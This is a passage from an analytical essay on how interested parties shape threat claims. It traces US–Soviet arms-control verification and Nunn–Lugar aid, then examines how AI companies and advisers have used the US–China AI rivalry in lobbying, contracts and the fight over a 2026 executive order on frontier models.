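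On October 1, 1998, the Pentagon merged the On-Site Inspection Agency into a new Defense Threat Reduction Agency. *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (Harahan and Bennett, 2002) traces the merger to fear of terrorists with chemical or biological weapons, doubts about the upkeep of American nuclear forces, and a wish to combine scattered programs. At the opening ceremony, Secretary of Defense William Cohen said that at least 25 countries had or were seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The inspectors now worked for an organization that would benefit from both agreements and new threats.

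### Measuring each other's explosions

Weapons scientists were also given a role in verification in 1988. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had still not approved it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately from a distance.

The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method Los Alamos had developed. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses down the cable. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the returning pulses show how quickly the cable is getting shorter. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The Soviets preferred seismometers, which measure how much the ground shakes far from the explosion.

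In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries tried both methods on the same explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. The Nevada test cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*. American participants were surprised by how well the teams worked together. The Soviets even let them bring their own drilling rig.

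On the day of the second test, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). That left little time to evaluate the results, and the White House had called CORRTEX its preferred method all along. But the experiment did help the negotiators agree on how to verify the treaty (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Lab-to-Lab*). The treaty took effect in December 1990.

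The laboratories gave up very little in return, since the treaty let them go on testing. Their method, CORRTEX, required a cable next to the bomb, so it could measure a declared test but could not find a secret one. It would have been of little use for verifying the complete ban that the laboratories had opposed in 1978.

The personal contacts were more valuable than the cable. About six weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed, Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, visited the closed cities where Russia designed its nuclear weapons. American and Russian laboratories began joint experiments and then worked on better ways to guard and account for plutonium and enriched uranium. Hecker collected the participants' recollections in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). In an account from CISAC, a research center at Stanford, he credited the early progress to trust between scientists. He thought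 progress slowed around 2000, even though American funding was rising sharply, because the programs had become "politicized and bureaucratized".

Hecker had run one of the laboratories, so he could be expected to prefer cooperation that scientists controlled. Still, the laboratories on both sides pressed their governments to remove obstacles to the work. It reached the American laboratories just as nuclear testing was ending and before Stockpile Stewardship, the program that replaced testing, had secured their budgets.

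### Nunn–Lugar

The Soviet Union left behind about 27,000 nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In late 1991 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to help the successor states secure and destroy the weapons. The program's official name was Cooperative Threat Reduction, but most people called it Nunn–Lugar.

At first the Pentagon had reason to dislike the Nunn-Lugar program, because Congress provided no new money for it and only allowed the department to transfer up to $400 million from its existing accounts. Nunn and Lugar explain in *The Nunn-Lugar Initiative* that these were operation and maintenance accounts and working capital. Spending on dismantling Russian missile silos therefore left less money for the upkeep of American forces, until Congress began to fund the program separately.

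Little of the money went to the Russian government as cash. A government asked for help with a task, such as dismantling submarines, and the Pentagon hired companies to supply the equipment or do the work. American inspectors later checked that recipients were using the equipment properly. From 1992 to 2005 the program provided about $7.2 billion in assistance to the four countries, according to the Wilson Center's *Nonproliferation*. Similar programs at the Energy and State departments helped push total annual spending above $1 billion.

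This gave American contractors a steady interest in disarmament. Defense Industry Daily's *The USA's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* lists contracts for Bechtel, Raytheon, Parsons and URS, and $75 million for Northrop Grumman to provide advice and support. Raytheon and Northrop Grumman were also two of the largest American arms makers, so they could earn money from both building and dismantling missiles.

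The last full count, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), dates from May 2013.

| Weapon | Soviet stock inherited | Removed or destroyed by May 2013 | Goal for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
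| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |

These numbers include some reductions that would have happened without Nunn–Lugar, since START I already required large cuts and many of the missiles were old. A warhead counted as "deactivated" has been taken off its missile, but the country may still have it. The program probably made the most difference in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory and could not easily have paid to remove them.

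The danger was also real. In 1994 Kazakhstan asked the United States to remove more than 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a metallurgical plant. An American team spent six weeks packing it in secret, then flew it to the United States. The early warnings about loose Soviet weapons were not threat inflation by Kaufmann's signs, because disinterested experts could see that the governments responsible for the material were nearly bankrupt.

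The Russian armed forces also came to rely on the program. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's own history, recounts that a few officers from the General Staff and the rocket forces came forward to work with the Americans. Requests for help increased when the ruble collapsed in 1998. After the September 2001 attacks, Russian generals asked for help moving warheads by rail to safer storage, and by 2013 the program had paid for 616 such trips. With American help, the generals spent less of their own money getting rid of weapons they could not afford to keep.

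Some of the program's American critics worried that the aid let Russia spend more on new weapons. Others simply wanted the money for something else. Spring's *The Defense Budget for Defense* (1995), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed spending it on the B-2 bomber. The Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act* complained that an emergency measure had turned into "a Pentagon bureaucracy" that destroyed few weapons. Cato's complaint was reasonable in the 1990s but looks much weaker beside the 2013 figures.

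### Whether grants kept scientists at home

American officials also feared that unpaid Soviet weapons experts would sell their skills. Between 1991 and 1994, Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent. In response, the United States and its partners set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid scientists for civilian research, and U.S. government departments started several programs of their own.

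Deborah Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists to find out whether such grants worked (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that the scientists worked at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied.

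Of the scientists surveyed, 21 percent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among those without. With about 300 people in each group, this 13-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Because the groups were the same size, the overall share should be 18.5 percent rather than 21. The published figures may count some answers differently.

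But grants may not have caused the whole gap. Western reviewers presumably favored good scientists with foreign contacts, who had less reason to consider a job in North Korea. Ball and Gerber had a partial answer. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, who had won funding too, though not necessarily from foreigners.

The survey also missed the people who caused the most concern, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, refused to let the researchers in. The survey's sponsors had a stake in the answer. The State Department paid for it through the program that supported the Moscow center, and Ball's employer took part in a similar program. Ball concluded that the programs worked and should continue to receive adequate funding. The evidence supports her conclusion that they worked, but it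 would be more convincing if the survey had had an independent sponsor.

Being willing to consider a job abroad is also different from taking one. Reviewing a study of these programs in *Book Review*, Vitaly Fedchenko (2012) quotes its finding that "the feared mass exodus of weapons experts never occurred". He also mentions Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist whose work in Iran came up in discussions at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2011. A single expert can do a lot of harm, so the small number who left does not prove that the fear was foolish.

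### What the American agencies did with the money

Fedchenko reviewed *Our Own Worst Enemy?* (2011) by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University. Weiner argued that the Defense, State and Energy departments all put their own interests ahead of finding civilian jobs for weapons experts. She gave a shorter version of the argument in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*.

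Permanent jobs were difficult to create in a collapsing economy, so the programs turned to paying scientists for a few months of research, which was easy, and counted how many they had "engaged". They could report tens of thousands of these scientists to Congress, though the number of permanent jobs never exceeded a few thousand. The Pentagon used its ordinary rules to choose American partners for converting factories, so it often picked the lowest bidder, even if that company knew nothing about Russia.

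The American weapons laboratories fought over the Energy Department's program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. Staff at the seven smaller laboratories called Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia the "three gorillas", and the large laboratories said the "seven dwarfs" only wanted to boost their budgets. In 1999 government auditors found that most of the project money went to the American laboratories and less than 40 percent reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. A second program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, kept decisions at headquarters and created ordinary jobs in Russian towns. The laboratories had little to do in it, often criticized it, and did not help save it when it ran into trouble.

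By 2008 the Energy Department's program to reduce the threat from former Soviet weapons scientists was paying many people who did not fit that description. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Robinson 2008), testimony to Congress, presented the GAO's findings from the payment records of 6,453 scientists. Of these, 54 percent did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists, so the program was helping to staff the organizations it was meant to shrink.

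A senior Russian atomic energy official told the auditors that the program was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that no longer needed help, but the Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 of them. It had also expanded into Iraq and Libya, which a senior official described as a way to maintain the program's relevance. The department accepted most of the auditors' criticisms but rejected their main recommendation, to fundamentally reassess the program.

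The threat claim fit the evidence in 1992, but 16 years later the department was still measuring its progress against a 1991 assessment. This is close to what the Cato Institute expected of agencies in general, although here the mission was to reduce a threat by cooperating with a former enemy. Despite her harsher findings, Weiner also concluded that both countries benefited, because the programs created more openness and good will than they would have had otherwise.

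### Russian secrecy and American suspicion

American visitors alarmed Russia's security services. Officials from several programs asked separately to see the same nuclear facilities and experts, and some Russians concluded that the real purpose of the visits was spying or "nuclear tourism". Because the programs created few jobs, it was hard to persuade them otherwise.

Biological sites were the most difficult because the Russian defense ministry's institutes stayed closed to foreigners. But in Kazakhstan, the program helped eliminate abandoned biological weapons plants because the new government had no use for them.

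After the GAO's report on the Energy Department, some American legislators asked whether the department's program was indirectly aiding Iran's nuclear program, since some of the institutes it paid also worked on Iran's Bushehr power reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*. Weiner considers it inaccurate to say that the United States was funding an Iranian weapons program, but the charge was damaging because the United States did pay institutes that worked on Bushehr.

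Russian officials later portrayed the cooperation itself as a threat. From 2022, they claimed that public health laboratories the Pentagon had helped equip in Ukraine were part of an American biological weapons program.

### Whether inspectors look for violations

Inspectors could in principle develop the same interest in bad news as the agencies they replace. If they never find anything, legislators may question their funding. But finding a serious violation may cause the treaty to collapse, which would end their jobs. Their safest course would be to report small, unresolved doubts that justify more inspections.

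In one small case, the On-Site Inspection Agency had to close a monitoring post, whether or not it wanted to stay. Ukraine said in 1992 that it had stopped making missiles at a factory in Pavlohrad, but the United States insisted that START I still allowed it to station monitors there. In January 1995, 26 people set up a post with more than 140,000 pounds of equipment and supplies. President Bill Clinton then agreed to remove them in exchange for occasional inspections. The post closed on May 31, and the agency packed up within about a month.

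UN inspectors in Iraq provide stronger evidence. Between November 2002 and March 2003 they carried out several hundred inspections and reported no proof of active weapons programs, although the American government wanted them to find some. International inspectors also repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement. But these inspectors answered to many governments, so a national inspectorate might behave differently.

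As another safeguard, American inspectors reported what they saw, and other officials in Washington decided whether it was a violation. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned, the evidence came from intelligence agencies.

Spying was probably a bigger problem than exaggeration. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq during the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Even if an inspectorate inside a defense department honestly reports that a country is complying, spies can use it as cover, which gives the host country a good reason to keep it out.

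### How the cooperation ended

Russia Matters, a Harvard project, points out that the cooperation had consistent support through changes of leadership in both countries. It continued despite ill will over the Kosovo war in 1999 and Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008.

Russia began to leave when it no longer needed the money. In August 2010 its president ordered a withdrawal from the Moscow science center without giving an official reason. Fedchenko reports one explanation, that institute directors could not control how the money was distributed because the center paid selected scientists directly. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* connects the decision to the declining political influence of Russian scientists, who had the most to gain from the center but could not save it.

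In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the Nunn–Lugar agreement on its existing terms. The agreement expired the following June, and a narrower one allowed some nuclear security work to continue. Russia ended most of that work at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the United States. It finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, largely at its own expense.

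The American organizations found work elsewhere, and the Pentagon's program eventually operated in more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2014 Nunn and Lugar wrote in the foreword to Harahan's history that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was still the "number one national security threat". They may have believed it, but it was also the strongest available argument for keeping the program.

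The inspections of long-range nuclear forces lasted longest. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Both countries suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty by blocking inspections, but did not claim that it had built a much larger force. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement.

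There is no public sign that inspectors in either country campaigned to save New START. They were mostly officers and civil servants under defense ministries, with few allies outside those ministries, and by 2026 they had not visited each other's missile bases for almost six years. Their stake in verification had helped carry out agreements that their leaders wanted, but it gave them no power to preserve a treaty once their leaders were willing to let it end.

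The source of the money also mattered. American weapons laboratories have accepted the end of nuclear testing for more than thirty years, while their own government has paid for a substitute for the tests. Russian institutes and generals depended on payments from a foreign rival, and those payments became less valuable as Russia grew richer and more suspect as relations worsened. If states want agencies that sabotage AI projects to move into verification, each government would do better to pay its own agencies.

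## AI companies and the rivalry between the United States and China

Much of what American politicians hear about China's progress in AI comes from companies that want to sell their products or block regulations. Like arms makers, these companies do some work for the military, but most of their money comes from investors and ordinary customers, who would want AI even if China had none. They cite the threat from China mainly in Washington, to argue for contracts, looser rules or limits on their competitors.

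The United States and China have no agreement to limit AI, so nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond to one. The closest evidence is how they have responded to smaller limits, such as domestic safety rules and export controls, and to a slowdown that some of them backed in September 2026.

### The charge against the companies

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue that American technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China because it served their interests. Liu's account in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, begins in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need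 billions of dollars from the government to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

Other executives and companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, mostly for other reasons. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on President Trump's AI plan, and cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centers faster, buy more AI for the government and loosen copyright rules.

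*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often cited hostility between countries and that several senators then repeated the argument. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

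The funding behind Liu's article is a reason for some caution. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation worries about global catastrophes and would probably welcome cooperation with China on AI safety. But Liu's account is more believable because she discloses these ties and names the foundation's grantees among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's policy of racing China.

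The article shows clearly that companies used the story of an AI race, but it is less convincing on whether they made officials believe it. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which cost American chipmakers money. The officials who prepared the controls had mostly come from research and government posts. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks similarly found that government officials and policy commentators had done the most to present AI as a security issue. They list technology firms' commercial interests among critics' objections to that framing.

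### What the rivalry is worth

Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The publication Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

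Such contracts matter much more to Palantir than to the companies that build the leading models. For Anthropic, $200 million was under 2 percent of the annualized revenue it reported in February 2026. American shipyards in the 1980s, by contrast, worked almost entirely for the military.

The companies also spend money on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor the industry and to oppose policies that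 it says would help China.

The companies disagree about regulation, so these totals do not measure a single campaign against it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules.

The companies' own investment is by far their largest stake. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and they have since raised that figure. A treaty that stopped companies from training larger models would threaten the return on that money even if it left every military contract in place.

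### Advisers with money in AI

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. Its members included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2021 the commission warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

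CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and his venture firms had invested in dozens of AI companies while he chaired the commission, and found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. His investments gave him a stake in the spending he recommended. But the warning had a reasonable basis, since China had announced its ambition to lead in AI and was spending public money to get there.

In 2025 Schmidt wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposed that states could deter each other from racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by threatening sabotage, an idea it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Wang was then running Scale AI. A few weeks before the paper came out, he bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale announced a new Pentagon contract on the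 day of the paper's release, and three months later Meta bought almost half of Scale and hired Wang to lead its AI work. Hendrycks runs a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, and has advised xAI and Scale for a salary of one dollar.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for holding back the most advanced AI projects, so it was probably not written to promote the companies that build them. Its call for military readiness better fits the business interests of Wang, who sold AI to the Pentagon, and Schmidt, who had founded a drone company.

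Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers, which soon managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in people believing the essay, but it is also evidence that he believed it himself, since he would lose money if his forecast were wrong.

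David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser until March 2026, is a venture capitalist who had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. According to White House ethics waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his AI holdings. Even an adviser who has sold everything may keep the friends and opinions he acquired as an investor, and may return to investing after he leaves.

### Companies that want opposite things

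Almost every company can use the rivalry to support what it wants, and they do not want the same things.

| Company | What it stands to gain | What it has argued for, citing China |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | Military contracts | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| Meta | Freedom to release products | Fewer rules, especially state laws |
| OpenAI | Data centers, training data and government customers | Faster construction, looser copyright rules and more government purchases |
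| Nvidia | Chip sales in China | Weaker export controls |
| Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors | Tighter export controls |

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2025, 13 percent of its total. It called the export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology. Sacks agreed that Chinese AI should run on American chips, arguing that a ban would encourage China to make its own. This reasoning helped change policy. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Trump administration's new priority was to export American chips and models around the world, after chip controls began to limit American companies' profits. The government later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under conditions.

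In August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia and other companies objected, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). Many of those models run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is an example of an exporter that plays down a threat when the response would close a market to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily" if it were allowed to build powerful AI first. Tighter export controls would also make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with his. In September 2025, however, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership. An executive estimated the lost revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic would have had little reason to give up that revenue if it were only using China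 to attract business.

Because the companies disagree, officials hear more than one estimate of the threat, as they did from the armed services during the missile gap. But none of the companies gains by telling officials that the rivalry matters less than they think. Nvidia argues for selling chips to China and Anthropic argues for withholding them, and both present their policy as the way to win.

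### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might control. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

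Anthropic lost its contract, and defense contractors had to stop using its models for military work. The company gained some popularity with the public, and its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within days. But it could not have counted on that when it refused, and it was still fighting the ban in court months later. Amodei had spent years urging the United States to stay ahead of China, including in military AI, but he turned down work that a company interested only in profiting from the threat would have accepted.

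The Pentagon's own threat claim was weak, because it labeled Anthropic's models a danger to its supply chain just after demanding wider use of them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use the company's newest models. The NSA was already using one of them, but the ban remained in place.

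### Whether China is racing

Officials who call AI a race often make two different claims. The first, which is much better supported by evidence, is that Chinese companies are close behind American ones and want to catch up. The second is that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first so that it can dominate the world.

On a leaderboard based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from about nine percent in early 2024 to two percent thirteen months later, as Abiri notes. Users vote for pleasant conversation as well as ability, and Brookings found in 2026 that American models still had a clear overall lead across many tests, including mathematics and long tasks. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far fewer advanced chips. The Lowy Institute expects they could follow closely even if an American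 company reached superintelligence.

Chinese AI companies keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and often legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

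American AI companies benefit from this accusation because it supports stronger protection for their models. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another company in February. The American companies also hold much of the evidence, since they can see who sends questions to their systems. The accusation may still be true, but outsiders cannot easily check how much the Chinese companies learned from the answers.

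If distillation matters as much as the official said, a country that spends more to get ahead also gives its rivals better models to copy. Distillation is also better evidence that Chinese companies can follow than that they are about to take the lead.

The evidence for the second claim, about China's government, is weaker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that year that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He argued that the real race to AGI was between companies based mostly in the United States. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is meant to spread the technology through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, the government says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not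 gathered the country's scarce computing power into one national project. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about competing in other areas, such as making models efficient.

Public plans are weak evidence of secret aims. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, a secret program to develop them. Spending is harder to hide. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while the four American giants planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, like some of their American counterparts, have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has described superintelligence as the goal.

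American politicians who believe in the race can fairly reply that it matters even without superintelligence. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, pointed out at a hearing that AI was already changing how countries fight wars and run their governments. At the same hearing, the security specialist Dmitri Alperovitch said that it would transform "every battlefield", according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. Models that find software flaws are already useful for spying and sabotage, and Chinese hackers had been inside American infrastructure for years before those models existed. A government could reasonably want to stay ahead of China in such tools without believing that the race will have a final winner.

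Graylin, a fellow of the Asia Society, takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition is real but that a strategy of maximum speed and maximum denial rests on an incomplete picture of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is more critical. It compares the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats, and it cites Snyder's *Myths of Empire* among its precedents. But Rendall and his colleagues accept that some of the people who warn about China probably believe what they say. They also fear that if Americans keep insisting that there is a race, China will feel compelled to start one.

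The companies' warnings vary in quality. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project went well beyond the evidence. Wang told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. This could only be true of government spending, because American private investment was several times China's. The Joint Chiefs counted selectively in a similar way in 1972, when they emphasized the Soviet lead in launchers over the American lead in warheads. Warnings that Chinese models are close behind have proved largely accurate.

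### Chinese companies and agencies

Chinese companies have divided interests too. Model developers want American chips. DeepSeek trained two of its best-known models on the H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the first American controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain when American chips are unavailable, because developers then have to buy from them.

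The Chinese government pays chipmakers to reduce the country's dependence on the United States. In 2024 it set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. American export controls gave Huawei and its backers a real threat to cite. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, thinks American policy has given Chinese officials more reason to seek complete independence in chips.

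Chinese agencies have sometimes claimed more about American technology than their evidence supports. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator relied partly on a proposal by American legislators to require tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the features existed. The concern was understandable, but a proposal in Congress is weak evidence about a chip that Nvidia had already built. The accusation also helped the campaign to promote Chinese chips.

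Outsiders know little about how these interests affect advice to China's leaders, because Chinese companies do not disclose their lobbying and the ministries argue in private. But American talk of a race seems to help Chinese officials and companies that favor one. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the American AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

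### The order that Trump postponed

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, officials worried about AI-assisted hacking, and the White House began drafting an executive order on the most advanced models. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it, so that officials and selected companies could find and fix weaknesses. The NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

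The Commerce Department, which already tested models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wanted to keep its leading role, but the intelligence agencies wanted that role for themselves. Some industry officials sided with the intelligence agencies and also asked the White House to cut the 90-day period to 14 days.

Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21, but the White House called it off about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

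Officials thought David Sacks supported the AI order because he had been briefed on it and had raised no serious objection. But he telephoned Trump that morning and told him that the order's voluntary reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Sacks also feared that a later administration would make the reviews compulsory.

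The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump and helped change his mind. Musk said he had spoken to the president only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Both men had an interest in denying the report, since polls showed that most Republicans wanted AI regulated. The anonymous officials who blamed them may have wanted to explain away their own failure.

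OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had both indicated that they supported the AI executive order, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Some officials also cited China as a reason to sign it, arguing that without reviews, China could turn new American models against the United States.

China may not have been Trump's main reason for delaying the order, though the rivalry gave him a respectable explanation for a decision he may have preferred anyway. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice.

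The argument about China had some merit. If Chinese models were six months behind American ones, and every American company waited 90 days to release each new model, half of the lead would pass before customers could use the model. A 30-day wait would take up a sixth of it. But the reviews were voluntary. A company could also keep using a model and training its successor during the wait, so the lead in research would shrink much less. And if Chinese companies depend on distillation, later releases would delay them too, because they could not copy a model before they had access to it.

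On June 2 Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. It cut the period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying new models, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance now at the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war". In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Cooksey noted that the government would still set the standard for which models counted.

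Sacks's call therefore delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the review period by two-thirds. This was a real concession to one part of the industry, though smaller than headlines in May suggested. On other occasions, the argument about China has failed completely. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws used the argument to defend it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

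### A slowdown the companies asked for

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said they supported a coordinated slowdown in AI development so that safety work could catch up. This is the closest the companies have come to facing an agreement that would limit their main business. Trump refused. He saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win, and his allies called the companies' fears exaggerated or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

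The companies could gain from a slowdown. If everyone stopped at once, the leaders would keep their lead and could save money on the next generation of models. A government-run agreement would also protect them from charges of conspiring to restrict competition. But a slowdown would put hundreds of billions of dollars of investment at risk, and some of their executives warned about dangerous AI long before they had a lead to protect.

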